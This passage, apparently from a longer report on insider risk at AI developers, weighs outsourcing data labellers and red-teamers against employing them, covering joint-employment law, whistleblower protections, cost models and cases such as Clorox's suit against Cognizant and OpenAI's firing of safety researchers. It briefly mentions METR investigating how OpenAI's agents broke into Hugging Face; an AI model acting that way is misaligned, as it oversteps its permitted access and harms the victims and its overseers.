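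Managing freelancers like employees proved expensive for Microsoft. In the late 1980s it used freelancers to test software and edit manuals. They wore badges of a different colour but worked on site in the same teams as employees, with the same managers and core hours. The US tax authority concluded that they were employees for tax purposes, and Microsoft then hired some of them and moved most of the others to temp agencies. The workers sued for benefits they had missed, mainly the right to buy company shares at a discount.

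A federal appeals court sided with these "permatemps" and held that Microsoft could still be the employer of people an agency paid. In December 2000 Microsoft agreed to pay $97 million to an estimated 8,000 to 12,000 people, or roughly $8,000 to $12,000 each before legal fees. The case depended on the ordinary legal definition of an employee. Labour law uses a different test for joint employment, but both tests consider who controls the work.

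That year Microsoft also limited agency temps to 12 months at a time, followed by a break of at least 100 days. This made them look less like permanent staff, but such limits make security harder, because the company has to vet and train new people more often and managers have less time to get to know them and notice when something is wrong.

Google has kept contract workers at a distance in other ways. In 2018 the Guardian reported on an internal training document that advised employees not to give temps, vendors' staff or contractors company T-shirts or invite them to all-staff meetings. The advice was meant partly to prevent leaks, but more to reduce the risk that a court or regulator would find Google to be a joint employer. Some of these precautions might well weaken the workers' attachment to the company and keep them out of conversations about security.

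A group of YouTube Music workers in Texas, employed by the outsourcing firm Cognizant, challenged Google's position. In 2023 an official of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces American labour law, found that Google was their joint employer because it exercised direct control over their supervision, benefits and hours. The workers voted 41 to 0 to form a union. Google refused to bargain, and the NLRB ordered it to do so in January 2024. Google's contract with Cognizant ended soon afterwards and the workers lost their jobs. An appeals court later set the order aside as moot, without deciding whether Google had been their employer.

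In September 2025 Wired reported that more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic had lost their jobs amid a dispute over pay and conditions. Google replied that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions.

The NLRB's current test is its rule of 2020. A company is a joint employer only if it has substantial direct and immediate control over essential matters such as pay, hours, hiring, dismissal or supervision. A broader rule from 2023 would have counted indirect control, or control that a company held but never used. A federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2024 before it took effect. The 2020 rule gives some examples that matter for security:

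| What the developer does with a vendor's staff | Direct control under the 2020 rule? |
|---|---|
| Tells them what to do, and where and when to do it | Generally not |
| Tells them how to do it, or writes their appraisals | Yes |
| Sets minimal standards for whom the vendor hires | No |
| Decides which people the vendor hires | Yes |
| Refuses to let someone continue on its project | No |
| Decides that the vendor must dismiss someone | Yes |

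Control also has to be substantial, so an occasional instruction would not be enough. But this narrower test gives Google only limited protection, since the official applied it in the YouTube Music case and still found against the company. Wage, tax and benefits laws have their own tests, and a developer could pass one and fail another.

Under the rule, a developer could probably require identity checks, record what contractors do on its systems, and bar anyone it distrusts without becoming their joint employer. Interviews about a worker's finances and foreign contacts would be harder to describe as minimal standards. The rule gives standards required by government regulation as an example of what a company may safely impose, so a law requiring vetting would reduce the legal risk as well as the security risk.

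A developer that employs its testers directly has no reason to avoid training them or telling them how to work. This is an argument for converting contractors to employees even if employees are no more loyal than contractors. It is strongest for jobs such as red-teaming, where the developer may want to discuss methods with the tester every day, and weaker for labelling, which the developer can supervise mostly through written instructions and automatic records.

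## Accountability: what can be done to whom, and who may speak up

Employment is also supposed to make people easier to hold to account if they cause harm. How true this is depends on the sanction, because some sanctions come with the job and others from the law.

### Sanctions against the worker

| Sanction | Against an employee | Against an outsourced worker | Depends on employment? |
|---|---|---|---|
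| Dismissal | The developer dismisses the person | The developer ends a contractor's engagement, or bars a vendor's worker from its project; the vendor may keep that worker on | Partly |
| Loss of unvested pay | The developer cancels shares and bonuses | There is usually nothing to cancel | Yes |
| Civil suit | For breach of the employment contract or theft of trade secrets | For theft of trade secrets, or breach of any confidentiality agreement the worker signed with the developer | Very little |
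| Prosecution | Under US federal law, up to 10 years in prison for stealing trade secrets and 15 for economic espionage | The same | No |
| Loss of reputation | Severe in a field with few large employers | Severe for a known specialist, slight for an anonymous freelancer | Not directly |

A developer can often dismiss a contractor more easily than an employee. The contract may let the developer end the work at any time, while many countries outside the United States require a good reason to dismiss an employee. But a contractor usually loses less than an employee does when dismissed.

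Loss of unvested pay is the only sanction here that is clearly specific to employment. The argument from loyalty already includes it, because in the bribery model it is part of what a worker loses with the job. Counting it again under accountability would overstate the case for employing people.

A civil suit is worth bringing if the defendant has money or the court can stop a rival from using what it learned. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two of its own former employees over trade secrets about consumer devices. All three defendants deny the claims. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports that OpenAI countersued in November, alleging that Apple had learned OpenAI's plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months there. Companies sue over people like these because they know a great deal and a wealthy company employs them. By contrast, the Sama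 worker whom Arends interviewed earned about $230 a month before tax, so she would need more than 360 years of pay to cover a $1 million judgment.

How much a damaged reputation harms someone's career depends on how visible they are. An engineer or a well-known independent red-teamer accused of theft may find that no large developer will work with them. But a freelancer who loses an account on one platform can often open one on another.

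### Workers in other countries

American trade-secret law can apply to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen or permanent resident, or if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. Copying files from a server in California might meet the second condition. Prosecutors would still have to get the person into custody. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia, and extradition from a country that does have one can take years. A developer that wins a civil suit in an American court may need a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

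None of this changes with the worker's employment status. A labeller in Nairobi would be as hard to bring before an American court on Meta's payroll as on Sama's, and a contractor in San Francisco is as easy to arrest as an employed engineer. Linwei Ding was a Google employee, but he might never have stood trial if he had used his one-way ticket to Beijing. Outsourced workers are harder to punish on average because many of them live far from the developer. If a developer wants to be able to take people to court, moving sensitive work to its own country would therefore help, even if a vendor continued to do it.

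### Holding the vendor to account

Outsourcing lets the developer pursue the vendor as well as the individual worker. The vendor may have an office and assets in the developer's country even if its workers have no assets there. Sama, for example, has its headquarters in San Francisco.

A contract can include an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to cover losses its failures cause. Vendors usually negotiate a cap, and a small firm can pay only what its assets and insurance cover. Audit rights let the developer inspect the vendor's records and premises, but they achieve little if nobody uses them.

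The contract can also require the vendor to impose the same security duties on its subcontractors. Without such a clause, a subcontractor may never have agreed to the checks the developer is paying for. The developer ordinarily could not sue the subcontractor for breach of contract, because the two have no contract with each other. Katya, the former content marketer, reached her project through two firms, and a duty imposed only on the first would not have bound the second.

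Ending the contract is quicker than any of this and doesn't require going to court. It is a stronger threat to a vendor that depends on one customer than to a vendor with many, as Mercor's quick recovery from losing Meta as a customer suggests.

An employee offers nothing comparable, since no support agent or engineer could repay the cost of a large breach. In theory, a developer may therefore have more financial recourse when it outsources. But damages cannot recover stolen model weights, and an indemnity that covers the developer's losses may not help users or the public.

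### What a contract leaves out

Economists have a well-known argument for keeping some work in-house even when the contractor is honest. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny asked in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private firm. They started from the premise that no contract can describe every aspect of quality in advance.

In their model, a manager can put effort into two things that the contract does not mention. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i on improving the service raises its value by β(i). Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, and a prime mark (′) means the gain or loss from one more unit. The manager keeps going until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

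| Who runs the service | Cost cutting stops when | Improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal for both sides together | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| In-house manager | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

The contractor controls the operation and needs no permission to cut costs, so it keeps the whole saving. It does not count the damage to quality, b, so it cuts too much. It has to negotiate a higher price to be paid for an improvement, and under the model's assumptions it gets half the gain.

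An in-house manager needs the employer's approval for any change, so the employer can weigh the damage it would do. But the employer can carry out most of the manager's ideas without the manager, who gets only half of the value the employer could not obtain alone. In-house managers therefore put too little effort into changes of every kind, including improvements. The model favours employment where cost cutting that a contract does not rule out would do serious damage. It favours contracting where new ideas matter more, or where competition and a good contract can restrain the cuts.

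Hart, Shleifer and Vishny applied this to prisons. They worried that private operators would save money by hiring less qualified guards and training them less, which is close to what people now fear about vendors' vetting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor could save $200 a year on each of its 1,000 workers, or $200,000 in total, by checking them less thoroughly. The weaker checks raise the yearly chance of a breach by one percentage point, and a breach would cost the developer $100 million. This adds $1 million a year in expected damage, so a developer that employed the workers itself would keep the better checks.

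If the contract caps the vendor's indemnity at $10 million, weakening its checks adds only $100,000 a year to what the vendor can expect to pay, which is less than it saves. If the vendor would also lose a contract worth $15 million in future profit after a breach, its expected loss rises by another $150,000 a year. The total of $250,000 is more than it would save, so it keeps the checks. A vendor whose contract is about to end doesn't have this reason to be careful, because it has little future profit to lose.

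The argument weakens if the developer can specify a precaution and verify it. For instance, a contract can specify a background check, and the developer can ask for the results. How seriously a team leader should take a vague doubt about a colleague is much harder to write down. Employment also doesn't make the developer itself careful about harm to others. Anthropic's own setting, not a vendor's cost cutting, switched off the biological-weapons filters on its feedback platforms.

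### Clorox and its help desk

A lawsuit by Clorox, the American household goods maker, shows how hard it can be to hold a vendor to a precaution even when the contract requires it. The outsourcing firm Cognizant ran Clorox's IT service desk from 2013 to 2023. According to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* in Today's General Counsel, agents had to confirm callers' identities through a Clorox system and notify the relevant people after any reset. Clorox says Cognizant repeatedly assured it that agents were following these rules.

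In August 2023 a hacker phoned the service desk that Cognizant ran for Clorox, posed as an employee and asked for access. Clorox alleges, quoting transcripts of the calls, that agents handed over passwords and reset the additional login protection with hardly any questions, twice in one day. Clorox had to shut down systems, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand for weeks. It is seeking $380 million in damages, including $49 million for repairs, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*.

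Cognizant replied that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity and had been hired only for limited help-desk services, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). It also blamed the damage on Clorox's own poor defences. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit go ahead (Atkins, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether Cognizant was at fault.

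If Clorox is right, this differs somewhat from the problem that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny described, because the contract specified the precaution and recordings of calls could have shown whether agents were taking it. But it seems that nobody at Clorox regularly checked. A few test calls from a Clorox employee posing as a forgetful colleague might have exposed the weakness at almost no cost.

Clorox's own staff could have made the same mistake, since an employee who answers dozens of calls a day can also skip a tedious check. Clorox would then have had nobody to sue for $380 million. It is instead suing a company large enough to pay, but more than two and a half years after the attack, the case had got no further than a dispute over whether Clorox could bring it.

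### Who may report a developer

Workers can also hold developers to account by reporting dangers and broken rules. This matters for insider risk because the people who use a system every day are often the first to notice that it is insecure. Anyone at Scale AI could have pointed out that clients' confidential documents were open to the public, but a worker who expects to lose their job for complaining has a reason to keep quiet.

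The main laws and proposals differ in whom they protect from retaliation:

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Developer's employee | Independent contractor | Vendor's employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes | No | Not against the developer |
| EU whistleblower directive | In force through national laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No protection of its own; the state's general law applies | No protection of its own; the state's general law applies | No protection of its own; the general law applies against the vendor |
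| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Yes | Yes | Against the vendor, which pays them |

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The section, reproduced on FindLaw, also bars developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. Other employees are protected if they report violations of the law, including SB 53.

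An earlier version of California's SB 53 included contractors in its whistleblower protections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists removing contractors among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as a serious gap because developers often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. It suggests that a contractor who works full time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Even when the worker is an employee, a developer can be fined at most $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages.

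New York made a similar change. The RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most capable models, originally had a section protecting employees, contractors and subcontractors. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law omits it. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The loss is limited because New York's general whistleblower law already covers independent contractors and, as LawAI notes, dangers to even one person. A contract red-teamer in New York may therefore have more protection than one in San Francisco.

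The EU directive, adopted in 2019, has the widest reach. It covers the self-employed and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It treats cancelling a contract for services as possible retaliation, and also protects companies that a whistleblower works for. People who go to the press are protected only in some circumstances, for example if they have already told the authorities and nothing happened.

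The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would let people report dangers to the public and security lapses that could allow someone to steal advanced AI. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double the pay they had missed, and no contract could waive these rights. But the bill defines an employer as whoever pays the worker. A vendor could not dismiss a labeller for contacting a regulator, but it is doubtful whether the bill would stop the developer from dropping the vendor. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no progress on the bill between its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025 and June 2026.

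### Meta, Sama and the smart glasses

In February 2026, Swedish newspapers published accounts from Sama workers in Nairobi who labelled video from Meta's smart glasses. The workers had seen footage of people using the toilet and having sex. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* says that the workers had no way to flag footage that seemed to have been filmed without consent, and could not refuse the work without risking their jobs.

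The worker Arends calls Grace says Meta emptied their task queues around midnight on the day the story appeared. Sama then began looking for whoever had talked and, by her account, threatened to "deal with" them. Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract and Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people, most of whom had worked on it, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reported that they had six days' notice.

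Grace says Sama told workers that the newspaper story was the reason. Sama's public statement attributed the redundancies to Meta's notice and said that it was following Kenyan employment law and supporting those affected. Meta maintained that Sama was the employer. That explains why Sama had to handle the redundancies, but not why Meta left. Neither company answered Arends before publication. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with Meta no longer trusting Sama with its users' most private moments.

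Whatever Meta's motive, more than a thousand people lost their jobs after a few of them spoke. The prospect of losing a contract can make a vendor take security seriously, but it also gives the vendor and every worker a reason to silence anyone who might embarrass the customer. Meta could not have removed its own employees as easily as it cancelled a contract with another firm. This supports the view that employees are better placed to object, as does the opinion of Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers' Association, that direct employment by Meta would bring better pay and protection. But Sama's workers were employees too. They were vulnerable because their employer could not risk displeasing its customer and because, in Kinyua's view, their country has little labour law for Big Tech to follow.

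### OpenAI's safety researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three employees well known in AI safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face. All three had pressed for more outside scrutiny or a slower pace of development.

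The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After a news site published details of an unreleased model's design, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages to communicate with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another safety organisation who was helping METR. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

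OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that the use of Signal, a messaging app it had not approved, was not the only reason for the firings.

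The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI and never received written reasons for their firing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote (quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised his conversations with Greenblatt, who denies leaking anything to reporters. Wang was told she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it.

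OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a justified response to careless handling of secrets, a punishment for dissent, or some of both. Disappearing messages could conceal a leak, but security-minded people also use them routinely. The case shows how much power a developer has over its employees. OpenAI could call them in, ask to see their private phones and end their careers there within about a week. It would probably have needed a vendor's help to question the vendor's workers in this way.

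Being employees gave the researchers a better chance of being heard but did not protect them from dismissal. Balesni had discussed his concerns with a board member and a senior executive, which few contractors could do. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, after the dismissals, 20 Democratic members of Congress asked OpenAI for an explanation by 13 November. Grace, by contrast, spoke to Arends under a false name.

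Employees may also have a legal claim. Balesni's conversations inside OpenAI might count as protected reports under SB 53 if he reasonably believed they concerned a catastrophic risk. In a lawsuit, he would have to show they contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove it would have dismissed him anyway. Messages to METR, a private non-profit, would not qualify because the law protects only reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company. A contractor doing the same job would probably have no claim under SB 53 for either kind of report.

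The money that discourages employees from stealing can also discourage them from objecting. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing their vested shares. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed that year, says the real reason was that he had raised concerns about its security with the board. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi finds this claim credible. OpenAI said at the time that it had not dismissed him because of those concerns.

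Outside evaluators have no OpenAI salary or shares to lose. METR published a report that revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but it depended on OpenAI for access and says that OpenAI redacted some of the findings of a later project. LawAI points out that SB 53 gives evaluation firms no protection from retaliation. Employees know more and have stronger legal rights, but a developer that brought all its testing in-house would lose evaluators who are freer to publish.

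The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic announced such rules in October 2026, when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems. It said employees should share information with METR's staff, except in categories such as model architectures. Extending such rules to contractors would take little effort, and a red-teamer on a three-month contract probably needs them more than an engineer who can ask a colleague in legal.

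## What outsourcing saves, and what it would cost to stop

A developer that employed its labellers and red-teamers directly could train them and supervise them closely. It would also have to pay them in weeks when it had no work for them.

*Firms' Use of Outside Contractors* (Abraham and Taylor, 1996) tested three reasons why companies buy in support services. An outside firm may pay lower wages and benefits, a company's workload may rise and fall too much for a fixed staff, and some work needs specialised skills that the company lacks. All three helped explain the decisions of American manufacturing plants in the 1980s. They also apply to AI developers, but how much each one matters differs greatly between a labeller in Nairobi and a physician in California.

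### Lower pay

Outsourced workers often earn less than employees in the same occupation. The National Employment Law Project's *Who's the Boss* (2015) puts the gap in the United States at 7 per cent for janitors, 30 per cent for port truckers and 40 per cent for farm workers. The organisation campaigns for low-paid workers, and the gaps may partly reflect differences between the two groups of workers. The Upjohn Institute, an American employment research centre, says companies probably also outsource for managerial and operational reasons.

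Pay for AI data work varies much more. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, who trains models for a living, describes one case. The writer's friend R, a mathematics student in Britain, earned money through Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. Outlier advertised $50 an hour for writing questions that would be difficult for a model. But half the tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour, and R earned nothing for a question that the model solved too quickly.

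xAI hires people for similar work itself and calls them tutors. xAI's *Model Behavior Tutor*, a job advert, offers $50 to $70 an hour, and xAI's *Systems Engineering Tutor* offers a technical specialist $45 to $100.

| Work | Who pays the worker | Pay before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Training Meta's AI in Nairobi | Sama | About $230 a month |
| Reviewing maths questions | Outlier | $25 an hour |
| Writing maths questions | Outlier | $50 an hour, if the question is hard enough |
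| Data work for people with PhDs | Scale AI | $80 an hour |
| Teaching a chatbot to be rigorous and truthful | xAI | $50 to $70 an hour |
| Teaching a chatbot systems engineering | xAI | $45 to $100 an hour |
| Expert work, on average | Mercor | More than $95 an hour |

xAI's rates are no higher than the vendors', so there is little sign that developers outsource expert work to get it at a lower wage. The Nairobi job is far cheaper, but mainly because of where it is. Meta could have doubled a Sama worker's pay for another $2,760 a year. Moving the same job to California would have cost many times that, whoever the employer was.

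Developers spend large sums on this kind of data. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, a note for investors, estimates that Scale AI's annualized revenue had reached $1.5 billion by the end of 2024. Google alone had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025. The essay by circe puts the 2024 revenue of Surge AI, a competitor, at $1.2 billion. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) also puts Mercor's payments to contractors at more than $4 million a day, which comes to about $1.5 billion over a full year.

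Vendors keep part of what developers pay, and they rarely disclose how much. In an example with invented numbers, if a vendor keeps 30 per cent, an expert who earns $95 an hour costs the developer about $136. If the developer hired the same person full time, and benefits and payroll taxes added 30 per cent to the wage, each hour would cost about $124. Recruitment and management might add another $12, so outsourcing may save almost nothing on an expert with steady work all year. Developers probably outsource expert work mainly because so little of it is steady.

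### Work that comes in bursts

Suppose a developer needs 1,000 data workers for the three months before a launch and 200 for the rest of the year, or 4,800 months of work in total. Employing 1,000 people all year would mean paying for 12,000 months, two and a half times what it needs. If it instead employed 200 people permanently and outsourced the rest, half the work would be in-house and no employee would be idle. Uneven demand is therefore a good argument against converting every worker to an employee, but a weak one against converting those needed all year.

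Demand for a particular skill can also disappear. As circe points out, a model that has learned from human experts can generate similar data much more cheaply than they can. A developer that gave permanent jobs to everyone who taught its model tax law would soon have to find them other work.

Experts whom a developer needs for only a few hours a week are the hardest to convert to employees. Suppose a developer wants a physician for ten hours a week and pays a vendor $200 an hour, or $100,000 over 50 weeks. If a full-time physician cost $400,000 a year with benefits, hiring one would cost an extra $300,000 a year for 30 hours a week that the developer could not use. Few physicians would want to give up medicine for this job, and those who did would gradually lose touch with the practice that made their judgement valuable.

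Giving the physician more grading would not solve the problem, because a developer that needs 40 hours of medical advice a week may want one hour from each of 40 specialists, and an emergency physician can't stand in for a dermatologist. Likewise, a project may need a number theorist this month and a statistician the next.

The developer could employ the physician part-time, and would then be able to vet and supervise the physician itself. But xAI offers no benefits to its part-time tutors. Someone who works ten hours a week with no benefits or shares has little more to lose than a freelancer, so hiring the physician this way would do little to increase loyalty.

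### xAI's tutors

xAI's competitors rely heavily on contractors from outside firms, whereas xAI has recruited many of its own data workers. In September 2025 it emailed staff on a Friday night to say that it was shrinking its team of generalist tutors. At least 500 people lost their jobs, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), which took the figure from Business Insider. Business Insider had seen several of the company's messages. These reports call the workers employees, but xAI also appears to have advertised for contract tutors who set their own hours, so the 500 may not all have had the same status.

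xAI then went looking for specialists. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes a drive to hire accountants, scientists and even comedians, which xAI paused by early June. A fuller Spanish version, Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*, adds that xAI had made another round of cuts in March. People with knowledge of the pause said it was temporary and happened at least partly because the human resources department was overloaded and often could not process new candidates.

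The team still had hundreds of experts that month, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), but the people in charge of training in medicine, law, science and finance had left. An engineer from Starlink, a satellite internet service, then replaced the team's head.

The overloaded department is an example of how direct hiring can slow a developer down. A vendor with a large pool of applicants can supply hundreds of people within days. A developer trying to hire employees that quickly may have to delay a project or rush the background checks, and rushing the checks would defeat one purpose of hiring directly.

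The cuts also weaken the argument that employees are more loyal, since a tutor who has seen 500 colleagues dismissed by email may not expect the job to last. Direct hiring didn't guarantee tighter control of equipment either, as xAI was willing to let remote tutors use their own computers if these met its technical requirements. None of the reports gives security as xAI's reason for hiring tutors directly, so it may not have designed the jobs with insider risk in mind.

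### Meta's drafted engineers

Meta gave data work to people it already employed. In early March 2026 it announced an Applied AI engineering organisation that would build a "data engine" for improving its models, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*. Each manager would oversee up to 50 people. Meta first asked for volunteers, but a month later it began transferring strong software engineers whether or not they wanted to go, according to The Standard's *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team*.

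In May Meta cut about 8,000 jobs and moved another 7,000 people to teams working on AI. NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) relied on an anonymous source for the second number. By June, Meta's Applied AI unit had roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers, according to News Ghana's *Meta's New AI Unit Nears Revolt Over Forced Transfers*. Much of their work was writing coding problems to train Meta's models. But one of the two teams in the original plan was meant to build tools and interfaces, so probably fewer than 6,500 people were producing training data.

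Meta said it wanted better data to train AI agents that could write and ship most of its software, as its models were still worse than people at such tasks. In a leaked recording of a staff meeting on 30 April, Mark Zuckerberg appears to argue that models would learn more from Meta's employees because they are, on average, considerably more intelligent than the people outside contractors can supply. Hindustan Times, which reported on the recording in *'We're in a phase where…'*, could not verify it. According to LatestLY's *Meta Layoffs*, Zuckerberg also cited the experience of Alexandr Wang, who had founded Scale AI before becoming Meta's chief AI officer, but called the plan a "hypothesis".

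Meta announced the unit several weeks before hackers attacked Mercor, so the breach cannot have prompted its creation. The breach could have made Meta keener to expand the unit. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, as Mint reported, at about the time transfers became compulsory. But the reports on Applied AI do not mention the breach as a reason, and Meta's plan to cut jobs and automate software development is enough to explain the timing.

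Many of the engineers hated the work. They called themselves draftees, and several told Wired that the tasks were soul-crushing. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff nicknamed the unit "the gulag", that someone interrupted a livestreamed meeting to insult an executive, and that Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Other engineers were relieved to have survived the job cuts. Zuckerberg admitted in a memo that the company had made mistakes and said it was working to address people's concerns.

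Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that Meta's leadership had decided to shrink teams by 60 per cent before Zuckerberg changed his mind, and that the episode left low morale and a mercenary culture across the company. The job cuts may have contributed more to this than the transfers did. In July Zuckerberg told staff that Meta's work on agents had not sped up as he had expected over the previous four months, though he still hoped for benefits within another three to six months.

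Meta also collected training data from its employees by recording their keystrokes, clicks and screens. More than 1,600 people signed a petition against the system. Meta paused it in June after finding that sensitive data had been visible to the whole company, according to *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026). No vendor had to hold this data, but the exposure was still much like that of Scale AI's open documents, except that the people who could see the data were Meta's own staff.

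The reassignment may have created more insider risk than using contractors, because it left Meta with a large group of resentful people who knew its systems well. But these were engineers who had joined to build products, not contractors whom Meta had made employees. People who had applied to Meta for a labelling job might have been glad of the pay and job security, and would have cost much less than its engineers.

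### Other costs and benefits of conversion

Ending a contractor's project usually costs a developer nothing, but dismissing permanent staff can be expensive. IBTimes UK's *The $145 Billion Lie* reports that when Meta cut jobs, it gave US employees 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service, and 18 months of health cover. If a developer dismissed 200 labellers on the same terms, and each had worked there for three years on $100,000 a year, it would owe each of them 22 weeks' pay, or about $42,000. The total would be roughly $8.5 million before health cover.

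A larger permanent staff also means more people with internal accounts, which employees normally keep between projects. A developer can restrict the accounts of labellers it employs, but that may be unpopular at companies where staff expect openness.

Converting contractors to employees has benefits apart from security. Someone who has spent a year writing questions for a model knows which ones it fails and which instructions confuse the graders. If that person works for a vendor, the developer may lose that knowledge when the project ends, or the vendor may use it to do better work for a competitor. An employee can also talk to the researchers who use the data and tell them when a rubric makes no sense.

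Workers would also gain from becoming employees. Outlier's users could not talk to each other on its platform, and R's messages to the company went to AI bots. Outlier eventually closed R's account over a violation that it refused to describe. Employees typically have rights to a minimum wage, overtime pay and sick leave, and a chance of promotion. Much of the extra money a developer spent on converting contractors to employees would go to the workers, so anyone who cares about them as well as the developer's profits should not consider it wasted.

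### When conversion pays for itself

To see whether the security benefit alone is worth the money, let C be the extra cost of employing a person for a year. Let p be the yearly chance that the person causes serious harm, H the size of the harm in dollars, and r the fraction by which conversion reduces that chance. Conversion pays for itself if:

p × r × H > C

The example below compares data labellers with administrators who control access to a developer's most important systems. All the numbers are invented, and r is one half for both groups.

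| | 200 labellers | 10 administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per person (C) | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Extra cost for the group | $12 million | $0.6 million |
| Chance of harm per person per year (p) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Harm one person could cause (H) | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Expected harm from the group before conversion | $8 million | $40 million |
| Expected harm after conversion | $4 million | $20 million |
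| Yearly saving | $4 million | $20 million |
| Saving minus cost | −$8 million | +$19.4 million |

Converting the labellers would cost more than the $8 million it could save at most, even if it made all of them perfectly honest and careful. Converting the administrators would cover its cost if it reduced the chance of harm by only 1.5 per cent, so a developer could justify it while doubting that employment makes people much more honest. If the developer thought conversion had a one in ten chance of halving the risk, and otherwise no effect, the expected saving would be $2 million, more than three times the cost.

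With these values of C, p and r, the dividing line is $60 million of harm per person. The physician in the earlier example would cost an extra $300,000, which raises the line to $300 million. Grading medical answers is very unlikely to let anyone do that much damage.

The administrators' result depends heavily on p. If conversion halves the risk, the chance of harm must be above 0.006 per cent a year, or 60 in a million, for conversion to save more than it costs. Known espionage appears much rarer among American government staff with Top Secret access, at about 48 cases per million people over 26 years, or roughly two per million a year. At that rate, converting the ten administrators would save only about $18,000 a year and cost $600,000. But the government vets these people thoroughly, some spies are never caught, and the figures exclude carelessness. The rate at AI developers could well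 be above 60 in a million, but nobody has measured it.

The labellers' result is more sensitive to cost. An extra $60,000 might be a reasonable estimate for moving a job from a poor country to a rich one. If the developer instead opened its own office in Nairobi and spent an extra $10,000 per person on better pay, managers and rent, converting 200 labellers to employees would cost $2 million and save $4 million. This assumes that local employment would still halve the risk, which is doubtful if the new jobs are as insecure as xAI's were.

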